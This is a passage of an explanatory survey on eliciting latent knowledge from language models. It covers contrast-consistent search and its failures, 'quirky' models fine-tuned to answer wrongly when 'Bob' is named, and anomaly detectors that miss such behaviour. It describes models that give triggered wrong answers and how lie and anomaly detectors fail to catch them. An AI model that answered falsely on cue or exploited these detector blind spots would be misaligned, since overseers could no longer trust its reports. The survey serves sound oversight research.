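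Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tried supervised probes and CCS on LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta. They trained the supervised probes on simple statements about subjects such as animals, inventions and chemical elements, then tested them on a subject they had left out, where accuracy ranged from 69 to 97%. Then they added negation, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

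Probes that had scored 81–83% on scientific facts scored only 37–41% on negated versions of them. A probe whose output was unaffected by "not" would have scored about 18%, so the word did affect these probes' outputs, but too little. When Levinstein and Herrmann added the original facts and negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy rose to 53–60%. The probes had evidently learned something that matches truth in plain statements but often differs from it when the statement is negated.

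CCS failed in a different way. When Levinstein and Herrmann gave it pairs of a statement and its negation, it reached a very low loss but an accuracy of only 50 to 57%. At one layer, its average output was 0.99 for statements without a "not" and 0.01 for statements with one. These outputs satisfy both parts of the loss, because each pair gets one output near 1 and one near 0, but only about half of the statements without a "not" were true.

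Normalisation would largely have prevented this if the probe had been linear. Once both groups have the same average activations, a linear probe gives them the same average score before the sigmoid, so it can't separate them completely. But the probes that produced these figures had a hidden layer of 100 neurons, which can detect differences that don't show up in the averages. Levinstein and Herrmann say that the other methods they tried gave similar results, and that some probes learned other features unrelated to truth. The experiment therefore shows that a low loss doesn't guarantee accuracy, but it is weaker evidence about the linear probes that Burns and colleagues used.

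Levinstein and Herrmann's conceptual argument doesn't depend on the type of probe. A probe that detects whether most people believe a statement also passes the consistency check. Requiring the probe to obey more of the laws of probability would rule out some alternatives to truth, but many would remain. They add that labels don't help separate truth from common belief, because people can only label statements they are sure about.

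They also warn against reading a CCS probe's output as the model's degree of confidence. If a probe assigns 0.6 and 0.4 to a contrast pair, changing these to 0.99 and 0.01 reduces its loss from 0.16 to almost zero, however unsure the model is.

### Two theorems about the loss

In December 2023, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, described the problem in general terms in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They had hoped to use CCS to detect deception.

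Their first theorem says that any way of answering yes-or-no questions has a probe with zero loss. Let $h(q)$ be 1 or 0 for each question $q$. It could stand for the true answers, their opposites, the SmartVault owner's beliefs, or the results of tossing a coin. Define a probe by $p(x^+)=h(q)$ and $p(x^-)=1-h(q)$. Substituting these into the loss gives

$$L_{\text{consistency}}=\big[h-(1-(1-h))\big]^2=[h-h]^2=0$$

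$$L_{\text{confidence}}=\min\{h,\,1-h\}^2=0$$

The confidence loss is zero because either $h$ or $1-h$ is 0. The probe's answer to the question is the average of its two estimates:

$$\tilde p(q)=\tfrac12\big[h+(1-(1-h))\big]=h$$

So the probe reproduces $h$ exactly. If $h$ represents the owner's beliefs, the probe is a human simulator, and CCS does not rule it out.

Real probes use a sigmoid, which never quite reaches 0 or 1, so the second theorem doesn't require those values. It shows that for any probe and any choice of answers, another probe gives those answers with the same loss. The pair with 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No" is again an example, with a loss of 0.05 and the answer "Yes". Swapping the numbers gives 0.2 for "Yes" and 0.9 for "No". The consistency loss is then (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, so the total is unchanged. But the probability of "Yes"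 is (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15, so the answer changes to "No". The loss is computed separately for each pair, so one can do this for any selection of questions and leave the rest unchanged.

The published proof subtracts each number from 1 instead of swapping them, which turns 0.9 and 0.2 into 0.1 and 0.8. Subtracting requires a small correction to the confidence loss, which originally rewarded probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. With the correction, both pairs have a loss of 0.02, and the subtraction again reverses the answer.

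Neither theorem shows that CCS will find such a probe, or that such a probe can be linear. But the restriction to linear probes may exclude very little on the training questions. Burns and colleagues fitted each probe on about 600 pairs, or 1,200 texts, and a probe on GPT-J has 4,096 weights, which is normally enough to fit almost any pattern of answers. The answers to new questions depend on which probe the fitting procedure selects. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that any success of CCS must come from this inductive bias, since the loss itself gives no reason to expect knowledge.

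### "Banana" and "Shed"

Farquhar and colleagues changed only the prompts to find out what the inductive bias favours. They used Chinchilla (a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters), T5-11B, and a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. For each setting, they fitted probes from 50 random starting points.

In one experiment, each pair of prompts contained a film review, with one prompt ending in "positive" and the other in "negative". The experimenters then added "Banana" to the end of both prompts in a random half of the pairs, and "Shed" to both prompts in the other half. On Chinchilla, the accuracy of CCS, PCA and a clustering method called k-means fell to about 50% for the sentiment of the review. PCA, k-means and many of the CCS probes instead classified the prompts by the added word, with 100% accuracy. Supervised logistic regression could still recover the sentiment,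 so the information remained in the activations but was no longer the most prominent.

This puzzled a reader of Farquhar, Varma and colleagues' companion post on the Alignment Forum. Both texts in a pair end with the same word, so a probe that only detected "Banana" would give them the same score and have a high consistency loss. The explanation in the discussion was that the model also represents the *combination* of the label and the added word. The table uses invented values to show an activation that represents this combination.

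| Label | Added word | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| positive | Banana | 1 |
| negative | Banana | −1 |
| positive | Shed | −1 |
| negative | Shed | 1 |

The activation passes the consistency check because it has opposite values for the two texts in each pair. Normalisation doesn't remove it, because its average is already zero across the texts labelled "positive" and across those labelled "negative". A probe that reads this activation classifies every Banana prompt as "positive" and every Shed prompt as "negative".

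Such combinations would be hard to exclude, because the truth of these texts also depends on a combination, that of the label and the review. A text ending in "positive" is true if the review is favourable, and one ending in "negative" is true if it isn't. CCS has to allow this combination, and nothing in its method distinguishes it from the combination of label and "Banana".

The effect was weaker in the instruction-trained T5, although some CCS probes found the added word even there. With Chinchilla on a dataset of encyclopedia topics, PCA and k-means still found the right answers, while CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the added word.

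### Alice's opinions

Ordinary prompts are more likely to mention someone's opinion than to end with "Banana", and the next experiment tested the effect of such an opinion. Each prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. Her opinion, randomly positive or negative, followed the review, and the prompt ended with "I think it is" and the label. On Chinchilla, all three unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion but not the sentiment of the review. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce this effect in Chinchilla and T5, but in the instruction-trained T5 the effect was clear only after several repetitions.

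Another experiment used short texts on fourteen topics and only implied Alice's opinion. Each prompt began with examples in which Alice named the right topic unless the text was about a company. In that case she gave the wrong answer because, according to the prompt, she was an anti-capitalist who avoided saying "company". The last example in each prompt left her answer open. Half of these final texts were about companies, and the experimenters chose the sign of each probe using only the other half, to test whether a probe that was right on other topics went wrong on companies.

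Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla were accurate on the other topics but gave Alice's wrong answer on companies. The probes differed only in their random starting weights, so it was a matter of chance which ones matched Alice's answer. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer. The instruction-trained T5 showed no effect, and probes on the original T5 mainly learned to distinguish companies from everything else.

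These results look like ARC's human simulator, and Farquhar and colleagues describe the probes as reporting the opinion of a simulated character. But they note in a footnote that when the prompt states Alice's opinion, a probe may only detect whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" match. If Alice thinks the review is positive, the text labeled "positive" both repeats her word and agrees with her, so a probe for matching words and a probe for her opinion give identical answers in this experiment.

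The implied opinion avoids this problem but has another. According to the prompt, Alice knows the usual answer about companies and deliberately gives a different one. A probe that matches her answers therefore tracks what she will say, not what she believes. Her answer is also what the model should predict, because it comes next in the text, so the probe may only be detecting likely continuations.

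Neither of these experiments demonstrates a human simulator, which would have to work out Alice's conclusion from the evidence. In one, her conclusion is written in the prompt, and in the other she lies. But both show that CCS can find something connected with a character instead of the correct answer, which is enough to make it unreliable.

Farquhar and colleagues also looked for a more natural case. They collected statements on which a political stance goes with a mistaken belief, and checked whether CCS would find the beliefs of people who hold that stance. It did not, and the probes were inconsistent and inaccurate. The cause may have been a bug, a model that was too weak, or probes that didn't carry over between datasets. Most of the researchers were still 90 to 95% confident that CCS can find other people's beliefs, and one was 75% confident. Their confidence rests mainly on theoretical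 arguments, because the one experiment designed to find such beliefs didn't find them.

### Prompts without a distraction

Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether leaving distractions out of the prompt avoids these problems. They used TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions, and compared a plain prompt with two others. One told the model to interpret questions literally and avoid popular myths, and the other gave the same instructions to a "Professor Smith". On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods were more accurate with either of these prompts than with the plain one, and adding the professor made little difference.

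*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on Mistral-7B, an open model, with a different set of deceptive claims. PCA scored 66% with the plain prompt and 79% with either set of instructions. CCS scored 66% with the plain prompt, 73% with the literal instructions and 76% with the professor. Supervised logistic regression scored 81% in all three cases. So the instructions made information about the truth easier to find without labels, but didn't give a linear probe more of it.

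A user who doesn't know the answers can't tell which prompt gives the best probe. Farquhar and colleagues argue that if the methods detected knowledge, an instruction to take questions literally shouldn't matter. The instruction might legitimately change the methods' scores a little, since it clarifies what counts as a true answer, but probably not by 13 percentage points when the supervised score stays the same.

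They also compared the answers that CCS and PCA gave to individual questions. In every case they tested, the two methods agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would have, as Emmons's derivation would suggest.

### How many sets of beliefs a model represents

Farquhar and colleagues doubt Burns's hypothesis that a model represents only a few truth-like features. They argue that representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, along with various superstitions, would help a model predict text from the internet. A layer can also represent more features than it has activations, because the features' directions can overlap.

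Farquhar and colleagues admit they have no solid evidence for this, and Burns had none for the opposite view. The two positions are closer than they seem. Burns allowed that a model might represent a particular person's beliefs if a prompt asked about them, and the experiments with Alice suggest that prompts do affect which features are prominent. Each prompt may make only a few features prominent, but those features may differ between prompts and might not always include the model's own beliefs.

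Burns planned to separate the model's knowledge from human opinion with questions that people can't answer. Farquhar and colleagues also object to this plan because a very capable model could simulate characters who aren't human, including other very capable AIs. These characters would confidently answer the same questions, so the test would not exclude them. A model reasoning about a claim might even simulate a copy of itself that is wrong only about that claim.

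One commenter went further and argued that a model trained only to predict human text has no knowledge of its own, only simulated people. In this view, the closest thing to knowledge would be an average of human opinion, before any adjustment for the particular writer. This seems too strong, because much text records things its writers could not have known in advance, such as football results and weather readings, and a model may predict that text better by representing the events themselves.

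ARC foresaw the general difficulty in 2021, when it described a reporter that adjusts its answers to look consistent. Farquhar and colleagues cite that argument and conclude that CCS gives no good evidence for more optimism. They are more than 95% confident that CCS is unlikely to help directly with making AI safe, and 70% confident that the same is true of unsupervised consistency methods in general. They would change their minds if someone showed that a network encodes its own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge, or found an objective way to tell whether the features a method recovers include the network's own knowledge.

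### Repairs

*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry et al., 2023) tries to improve CCS by replacing its loss with one that has an adjustable setting. At one value, the new loss produces almost the same probe as CCS, and at a better value, the probe seems to be somewhat more accurate. Farquhar and colleagues note that the improved probes give probabilities clustered around 0.5, which makes it doubtful that they represent a model's confidence. Higher accuracy on questions people can answer also doesn't rule out that a probe has found a human simulator.

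Laurito and colleagues changed the normalisation instead, to remove distractions such as "Banana". Their method, Cluster-Norm, averages the activations of the two texts in each pair and sorts the pairs into clusters with similar averages. It then normalises each cluster separately.

The invented activation from the Banana experiment shows why this helps. Across the whole dataset, the activation averages 0 for texts labelled "positive", so subtracting the average changes nothing. But if the pairs with "Banana" form their own cluster, the activation is 1 for every text labelled "positive" in that cluster, so their average is 1 and subtracting it leaves 0. The same happens for the other three combinations of label and cluster. Information about the sentiment remains as long as each cluster contains both favourable and unfavourable reviews.

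The table gives the accuracy on the sentiment of film reviews for Mistral-7B, in per cent.

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster-Norm | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words | PCA | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68 | 69 | 85 |

Cluster-Norm recovers much of the lost accuracy in three of the four cases. With ordinary normalisation, Alice's opinion reduced most CCS probes on Mistral-7B to chance accuracy on sentiment, but only a few of them predicted her opinion. Probes on other models predicted it more often, though less often than Farquhar and colleagues had found. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result of the implied-opinion experiment on any of three models. CCS stayed accurate on all three with either kind of normalisation. The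 strongest evidence that CCS learns to predict a character's answers therefore comes from a single model, Chinchilla.

Cluster-Norm made no difference to the TruthfulQA-style comparison of prompts, and Laurito and colleagues say it doesn't separate a model's knowledge from simulated knowledge. It can only remove something that divides the prompts into recognisable groups, and what most people believe about each question doesn't necessarily do that. If the clusters did follow people's beliefs, they would also follow the truth wherever the two agree, and the normalisation would remove both. The method relies on the cluster averages containing no information about the right answer, which Laurito and colleagues say seemed to hold in practice but needs further study.

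*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reformulates CCS to solve a different problem, its dependence on random starting weights. On one dataset, CCS accuracy averaged 71% across 30 starts, with a standard deviation of 14 points. The new version looks for directions along which the activations for the two texts in a pair nearly cancel when added, relative to how much the activations vary along those directions. Its matrix calculation needs no random start, and its accuracy is similar to that of CCS.

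The calculation also gives each direction an eigenvalue, a number that indicates how well the direction satisfies this condition. If several directions satisfy it well, the dataset does not isolate a single feature, which was true of the datasets on which CCS was unreliable. Finding several such directions would have been a useful warning in the experiments with Alice. But the warning would not identify which direction represents the model's knowledge, and it would not appear if the truth and a person's beliefs matched throughout the data.

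By 2026, nobody had published an unsupervised method that passes this test, and most of those that Canavan and colleagues tried tended, like CCS, to pick up prominent features. Methods that use labels have difficulty too. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three language models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 human-reviewed responses. They used these responses to test eight probes from earlier work, and many failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character.

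## 2023 and 2024: models trained to err when "Bob" is asking

Few of the questions in the CCS experiments were disagreement cases, so even high accuracy did not show whether a probe tracked the truth or somebody's opinion. To produce disagreement cases, Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" is in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" is. An experimenter using one of these "quirky" models knows both the correct answer and the wrong answer the model has learned to give, and can check which of the two a probe's output matches.

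The first version of the benchmark, from December 2023, covered only mathematics. By 2024 it had 12 datasets, and Mallen and colleagues had fine-tuned eight base models on each, for a total of 96 quirky models. Five of the datasets are arithmetic. The other seven cover capital cities, hemispheres, city populations, authors, science questions, sentiment, and whether one sentence follows from another.

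### Alice's labels and Bob's labels

In the addition dataset, the model reads an equation and judges whether it is true. Alice uses the correct sum. Bob adds 1 to the first digit of the sum, so he takes 297 + 73 to be 470 instead of 370.

| Equation | Alice's label | Bob's label |
|---|---|---|
| 297 + 73 = 370 | true | false |
| 297 + 73 = 470 | false | true |
| 297 + 73 = 375 | false | false |

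In the first two rows, Bob's label differs from the correct one. If Bob's name is in the prompt and a probe classifies the first equation as true, its output matches the correct label, and if it classifies the equation as false, its output matches Bob's. The third row can't distinguish the two because both labels are the same. Bob consistently applies a faulty rule, which differs between datasets and sometimes gives the right answer.

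Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned the models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. For a table of weights $W$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the corrected table is

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns. If $d$ is 4,096 and $r$ is 8, for example, $W$ contains about 16.8 million numbers and the correction only 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A quirky model is therefore an ordinary language model with a fairly light modification.

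### From the SmartVault to Alice and Bob

Each part of the benchmark has a counterpart in ARC's thought experiment.

| Quirky models | Eliciting latent knowledge |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned language model | Predictor |
| Probe on its activations | Reporter |
| Alice's easy questions | Scenarios that people can label correctly |
| Bob's hard questions | Scenarios that people can't check, where the model's output is unreliable |
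| Alice's label for one of Bob's questions | The direct translator's answer |
| Bob's label | The human simulator's answer |

Every question has a difficulty score. The population dataset, for instance, asks whether a city has more than a certain number of inhabitants, and the smaller the city, the harder the question counts as being. Mallen and colleagues could therefore train a probe on one kind of question and test it on another:

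- From Alice to Bob, only the name changes. The test is whether the probe keeps giving correct answers when the model doesn't.
- From easy to hard, only the difficulty changes, so the model's output remains a good guide.
- From Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones, both change. This is the closest match to the SmartVault.

A probe trained on Alice's questions may have learned to detect either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, because the two match on those questions. They differ on Bob's questions, so testing the probe on those can distinguish the two possibilities. If the probe still tracks the correct answer, Mallen and colleagues call this context-independent generalization.

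Without this property, a probe would be almost useless for its intended purpose, because the owner could learn as much by reading the model's output. The test also addresses Christiano's doubt about CCS, which was that a direction in the activations might predict correct answers only because the model was about to give them.

### How much of the gap the probes close

To compare methods, Mallen and colleagues report the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between a weak baseline and a strong ceiling that a method closes:

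$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{probe}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

All three quantities are AUROCs measured against the correct labels. The floor is the score of the model's own output when Bob's name is in the prompt, and the ceiling is its score when Alice's is. On hard questions, the floor averages 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe trained on Alice's easy questions scores 0.79 on Bob's hard ones:

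$$\frac{0.79-0.53}{0.87-0.53}=\frac{0.26}{0.34}\approx 0.76$$

The published figure is 75%, and rounding in the three inputs is enough to explain the difference.

A quirky model's answers aren't random, even though a floor of 0.53 is close to the score for random guessing. If Alice and Bob disagreed about every question and the model imitated Bob perfectly, the floor would be 0, because the model would rank every false statement above every true one. The actual floor is higher partly because Bob is right about some questions. A probe that repeated the model's output would score the same as the floor and have a PGR of zero, so the best probe's PGR of 75% is good evidence that it does something else.

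When the questions were no harder than those in training, the best method closed 89% of the gap. Logistic regression on contrast pairs was the best method in both cases. In the first version, which used mathematics questions, the difference in means had generalized best. The ranking of the methods changed as the benchmark grew, so I would be wary of choosing a method based on that ranking.

CCS did worse, with a PGR of 0.54. Because it needs no labels, an experimenter can also fit it on all the data, including Bob's questions and the hard ones, but its PGR then fell to 0.15. A likely reason is that truth and agreement with the model's upcoming output both pass the consistency check. If a text ending in "true" matches that output, the same text ending in "false" doesn't. The two features coincide on Alice's questions but can differ on Bob's, and CCS tends to find whichever is more prominent.

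EleutherAI also used the benchmark to test a successor to CCS called VINC-S, which a team there and elsewhere had developed in spring 2023. It scores each direction on four properties and picks the one with the best weighted total:

- Scores vary widely between statements.
- A statement and its negation get opposite scores.
- Paraphrases of a statement get similar scores.
- Labelled true and false statements have different average scores.

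A standard matrix calculation finds the best direction without random starts. In transfer from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones, the best weightings reached an average AUROC of 0.648 over all layers, compared with 0.63 for the difference in means and 0.611 for PCA on contrast pairs. EleutherAI called the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful. The best weightings gave no weight to negation consistency, the idea that CCS started from, and that term lowered performance in the average over all layers. One limitation is that the contrast pairs include an answer at the end, whereas fine-tuning had trained the models to produce their answer after the prompt. The probes therefore used activations of a kind that fine-tuning had not shaped.

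### Earlier and later layers

The probes worked best in the middle layers. In later layers, their predictions increasingly matched what the model was about to output, which was often wrong for Bob's questions. An experimenter therefore needs to choose a layer without using the correct answers to Bob's questions, since nobody would have such answers in a real application.

Mallen and colleagues choose a layer they call the Earliest Informative Layer. They measure how far each probe's AUROC is above 0.5, the score for guessing, on held-out questions of the kind it was trained on. They then choose the first layer whose margin is at least 95% of the largest. Suppose the best layer has an AUROC of 0.98 on Alice's easy questions, which is 0.48 above guessing. Since 95% of 0.48 is 0.456, they would choose the first layer with an AUROC of at least 0.956, even if later layers score slightly higher.

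The rule resembles the proposal by Christiano and colleagues to penalise reporters that depend on variables computed late. The drift in later layers is the first measurement to support that proposal on disagreement cases. In these models, the correct answer seems to be available before the answer the model will give.

However, the benchmark's design makes this order likely. The obvious way to apply Bob's rule for addition is to work out the correct sum and then change its first digit. A model that does this should have a layer that contains the correct answer but not yet Bob's. None of the benchmark's arithmetic tasks resembles ARC's hacked-camera counterexample, in which the owner's belief is determined before the truth is.

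The position of Bob's name in the prompt template can also matter, because a model that reads from left to right can't use the name when it processes the words before it. If the name comes after the equation, the model has to process the equation before it has any information about whose rule applies, which favors representing the correct answer in the same way for both characters. If the name comes first, the model could in principle apply Bob's rule from the start. Success with the name first is therefore better evidence that the model represents the truth regardless of who is asking.

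The wording of a prompt also affects whether the model's answer counts as an error. One template in the population dataset asks whether a character *thinks* that a city has more than a certain number of inhabitants. If Bob has a false belief about the city, the model's answer is still true, because it correctly describes what Bob thinks. The answer is wrong only if one takes the question to be about the city's actual population.

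### Detecting Bob without knowing the answers

Mechanistic anomaly detection is less ambitious than probing for the correct answer, since it aims only to flag when a model has produced its answer in an unusual way. The idea comes from ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Christiano wrote in November 2022. In a set of trusted videos, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault and light reflects off it. If researchers could explain how the predictor's weights produce this regularity, they could check whether the same explanation applies to a new video. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect copy between two frames. The video looks normal, but the original explanation fails because the camera now shows an object the robber built to look like the diamond.

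ARC was looking for anomalies in how a model processes an input, which can occur when the input is ordinary and be absent when it is unusual. ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation, so experimenters have used statistics instead.

The detector that Mallen and colleagues built has two steps. They trained a probe at each layer to predict the model's output on Alice's easy questions. For each new question, they then compared the full set of probe outputs with the pattern on Alice's questions. A common measure of how unusual such a set is, and one they tested, is the Mahalanobis distance:

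$$D(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

$x$ is the list of probe outputs, $\mu$ is their average on trusted questions, and $\Sigma$ measures how much they vary and how closely they move together. Suppose there are two probes, one at an early layer and one at a late layer. On Alice's questions, each has an average score of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9 because they nearly always agree. If both give a new question a score of 1, the distance is about 1.0. If the early probe gives 1 and the late probe gives −1, the distance is about 4.5, because the two scores rarely disagree this much, even though each is ordinary by itself. One would expect such a disagreement when a model works out the correct answer and then replaces it with Bob's.

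This approach distinguished Bob's questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.94 to 0.95 across the datasets, without any examples of Bob's behaviour in training. According to EleutherAI's *mad research update*, the AUROC was close to 0.99 on datasets where the models had learned Bob's errors well.

### Sixteen Alices and sixteen Bobs

The same update points out that a detector could get a perfect score in that experiment from the name alone, because every trusted prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob". Such a detector would be flagging an unusual input, which is what ARC wanted to avoid.

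Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, repeated the test with 16 names for characters who, like Alice, answer correctly and 16 for characters who follow Bob's rules. The detectors learned from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. They were tested on hard questions with the other twelve and with twelve Bob-like names, so every name in the test was new to them. With this change, detection on Mistral 7B was as hard or harder on every dataset except modular addition, and much harder on many.

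With the new names, the best detector that had seen only trusted questions averaged 0.85 on Mistral 7B, while one that could also use unlabelled test questions averaged 0.94. The second set-up suits a developer who can collect suspicious cases and study them later, but it doesn't help if the first anomaly is already a disaster.

Llama 3.1 8B was harder still, with best averages of 0.76 and 0.79 in the two set-ups. For both models, the detectors did much better on arithmetic than on the other datasets. The mean across detectors was between 0.86 and 0.97 on the five arithmetic datasets. The table gives the mean across detectors for the other datasets that Johnston and colleagues report.

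| Dataset | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Did Llama learn Bob's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.91 | 0.49 | yes |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 | yes |
| Hemisphere | 0.80 | 0.52 | no |
| Sentence inference | 0.74 | 0.53 | no |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 | no |

The last three failures on Llama mean little, because there was hardly any anomalous behaviour to find. Sentiment and population are the informative cases, because Llama did answer differently for the two kinds of character on both, yet the detectors did no better than guessing. The population data have a serious flaw: the correct label was "true" for all of the easy questions with Alice-like names and for none of the hard ones. A detector might well have flagged all the hard questions as anomalous. But detection scored 0.91 on Mistral with the same data, so the flaw can't fully explain the failure on Llama.

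EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* reports that the distance between the average activations for the two kinds of character, relative to the overall variation, was a good predictor of how well detection worked. Llama's activations were less separated than Mistral's, although Llama was the better model on most of the datasets. EleutherAI found the results discouraging because a model could apparently develop important anomalous behaviour that these methods would miss. It gave anomaly detection a lower priority as a result. Two models and two clear failures are too little evidence to conclude that detection gets harder as models improve, and Johnston and colleagues leave that question open.

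The detectors also seem to respond more to which character is asking than to wrong answers. On Mistral, a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance of the activations had an AUROC of 0.83 on questions where Alice and Bob agree and 0.79 on questions where they disagree. If it were responding to errors, it should have done better where they disagree. This may be the right behaviour for an anomaly detector, because a model that follows a faulty rule is untrustworthy even when the rule gives the right answer. In the SmartVault, though, such a detector would flag many plans that leave the diamond in place.

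Johnston and colleagues also trained a probe to tell common misconceptions from correct statements and used its score as an anomaly detector. They based it on MacDiarmid and colleagues' probes, which detected triggered behaviour almost perfectly, but its AUROC on the quirky Mistral models was only 0.64. The features that a model's activations share when it reads misconceptions don't reliably appear when it applies one of Bob's rules.

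### What Bob has in common with a human simulator

Before the quirky models, researchers had tested methods for eliciting latent knowledge on standard question-answering datasets. As EleutherAI argues, those datasets were not designed to show whether a method still works when the model is untruthful or the questions are too hard for the labellers. The quirky models provide both conditions, along with correct labels for every question, which would not be available in any realistic case of ELK. A method that fails on them is unlikely to succeed where the truth is harder to find, and the benchmark has already exposed a weakness of CCS.

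Success is harder to interpret. Bob's beliefs come from a simple rule, whereas ARC's human simulator has to work out what a person would conclude from the evidence. The models could also answer many of the questions before learning Bob's rules. Johnston and colleagues often saw their models learn the correct answers first and only later learn to answer differently for Bob-like names. Training kept rewarding the model for working out the truth when Alice asked, which favored keeping a simple representation of the correct answer. The model may produce Bob's answers by applying a small correction to that representation.

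ARC had warned that toy problems would tend to be easy in this way. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes several, including a grid in which a robot has to protect a diamond from a robber. It says there is very little reason in such cases to expect the human simulator to be easier to learn than the direct translator, so simply training a classifier should work. The same seems true of addition problems such as 297 + 73.

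A more basic difficulty is that the benchmark tests for only one kind of human simulator. Suppose a probe reads off what most people would say. Most people would say that 297 + 73 is 370, so this probe would give the correct answer when Bob's name is in the prompt, and its PGR would be close to 100% on questions that people can answer. The same is true of a probe that reads off what Alice would say. Yet both probes are human simulators and would be wrong about the diamond if Alice and most other people believed the faked video. The transfer from Alice to Bob rules out probes that follow the model's output or the opinion of whichever character the prompt names, but not probes that follow opinions that happen to be correct throughout the benchmark.

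The second exclusion matters because unsupervised probes had tracked a character's opinion in the experiments with Alice and film reviews. Here supervised probes mostly did not, even though some of the templates included a question about what the character thinks. This may be partly because the probes were trained only on correct labels, so there were no labelling mistakes for them to fit.

ARC's post also suggests a more natural test that needs no fine-tuning. A character in a story may answer a factual question wrongly because the model lacks the answer, or because the model expects the character not to know it. The output is the same in both cases, but the model has latent knowledge of the answer only in the second. A quirky model is an artificial version of that second case. Telling the two cases apart in an ordinary model would be more relevant to the human simulator, because the model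 would have inferred the character's ignorance from the story.

### Later accounts of the benchmark

Later work often cites the quirky models for their main finding. *Split Personality Training* (2026), for example, cites them as evidence that linear probes can recover correct answers when a model's output is wrong. That summary is accurate, but the experimenters had trained the quirky models to give those wrong answers. *Split Personality Training* instead trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows.

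In *MechELK*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) test a method on what they call the Quirky LM dataset. The method looks for features in a model's activations that raise the probability of the correct answer, keeps those with a large enough effect, and adds them to the activations to change what the model says. They report accuracies of 83.1% on Llama-3-8B and 87.4% on Llama-3-70B, compared with 76.8% and 81.2% for CCS.

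They describe the benchmark as 1,200 factual questions, but the original consists of 12 datasets, five of them arithmetic. They credit Mallen and colleagues with introducing ELK and proposing CCS, but ARC introduced ELK in 2021, and Burns and colleagues proposed CCS in 2022. None of the three models they test is among the original quirky models, so the experiment would have required fine-tuning new ones, which they don't describe. They also report no results on transfer from Alice to Bob or from easy to hard questions, which the benchmark is meant to measure, and their accuracies can't be compared with AUROC or PGR.

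The headline numbers are also inconsistent with the paper's other figures. Park and colleagues give average accuracies of 84.7% for MechELK, 78.5% for CCS and 75.6% for a plain linear probe, but the six results in their main table average 83.4%, 74.0% and 68.4%. They also report that their method produces 34% fewer false positives than direct probing, but the rates they list, 12.7% and 28.4%, amount to a 55% reduction.

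Even with correct arithmetic, the result wouldn't show that the model knew the answers, because the method as they describe it uses the correct answer to each question as an input. It compares the activations for the correct answer with those for the wrong ones, selects features by how much they raise the probability of the correct answer, and steers the model with those features. If the model then answers correctly, it may have known the answer all along, or the selection may have supplied it. The owner of the SmartVault would have to know whether the diamond was still in the room before using the method.

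## Reporters trained on labels that contain mistakes

ARC argues that if people make labeling mistakes that a reporter can predict, a reporter that copies the mistakes scores better than one that tells the truth. Friedl and colleagues proved that every AI with the maximum reward would then copy the mistakes. But training rarely reaches the maximum. A network sees a limited number of examples, and the truth may be easier to learn than the mistakes. Several teams have therefore trained models on flawed labels, and the results depend heavily on the kind of mistakes in the labels.

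### Random, systematic and shared mistakes

Suppose 20% of the labels on a set of yes-or-no questions are wrong. If the labeller pressed the wrong key at random, nothing about a question indicates whether its label is wrong. The best a reporter can do on new questions is to put 80% probability on the true answer, for an average loss of

$$-0.8\ln 0.8-0.2\ln 0.2\approx 0.50$$

Given enough examples, training should therefore lead to the truth despite the mistakes.

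If the labeller instead gets exactly the longest 20% of the questions wrong, an honest reporter still has a loss of about 0.50, but a reporter that reverses its answers to those questions can get close to zero. Whether a reporter copies systematic mistakes like these depends on how hard the pattern is to learn, and a complicated pattern may take more examples than the training set contains.

Mistakes that also appear throughout a model's pre-training text should be even easier for a reporter to copy. If a popular misconception appears there thousands of times, the model may already represent what most people would say. A few examples could then be enough to train the reporter to give the popular answer, even on misconceptions that its own training labels never covered. The SmartVault owner's mistakes are of this kind because they follow from ordinary beliefs about cameras and thieves, which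 are common in human writing.

### A vault made of Python code

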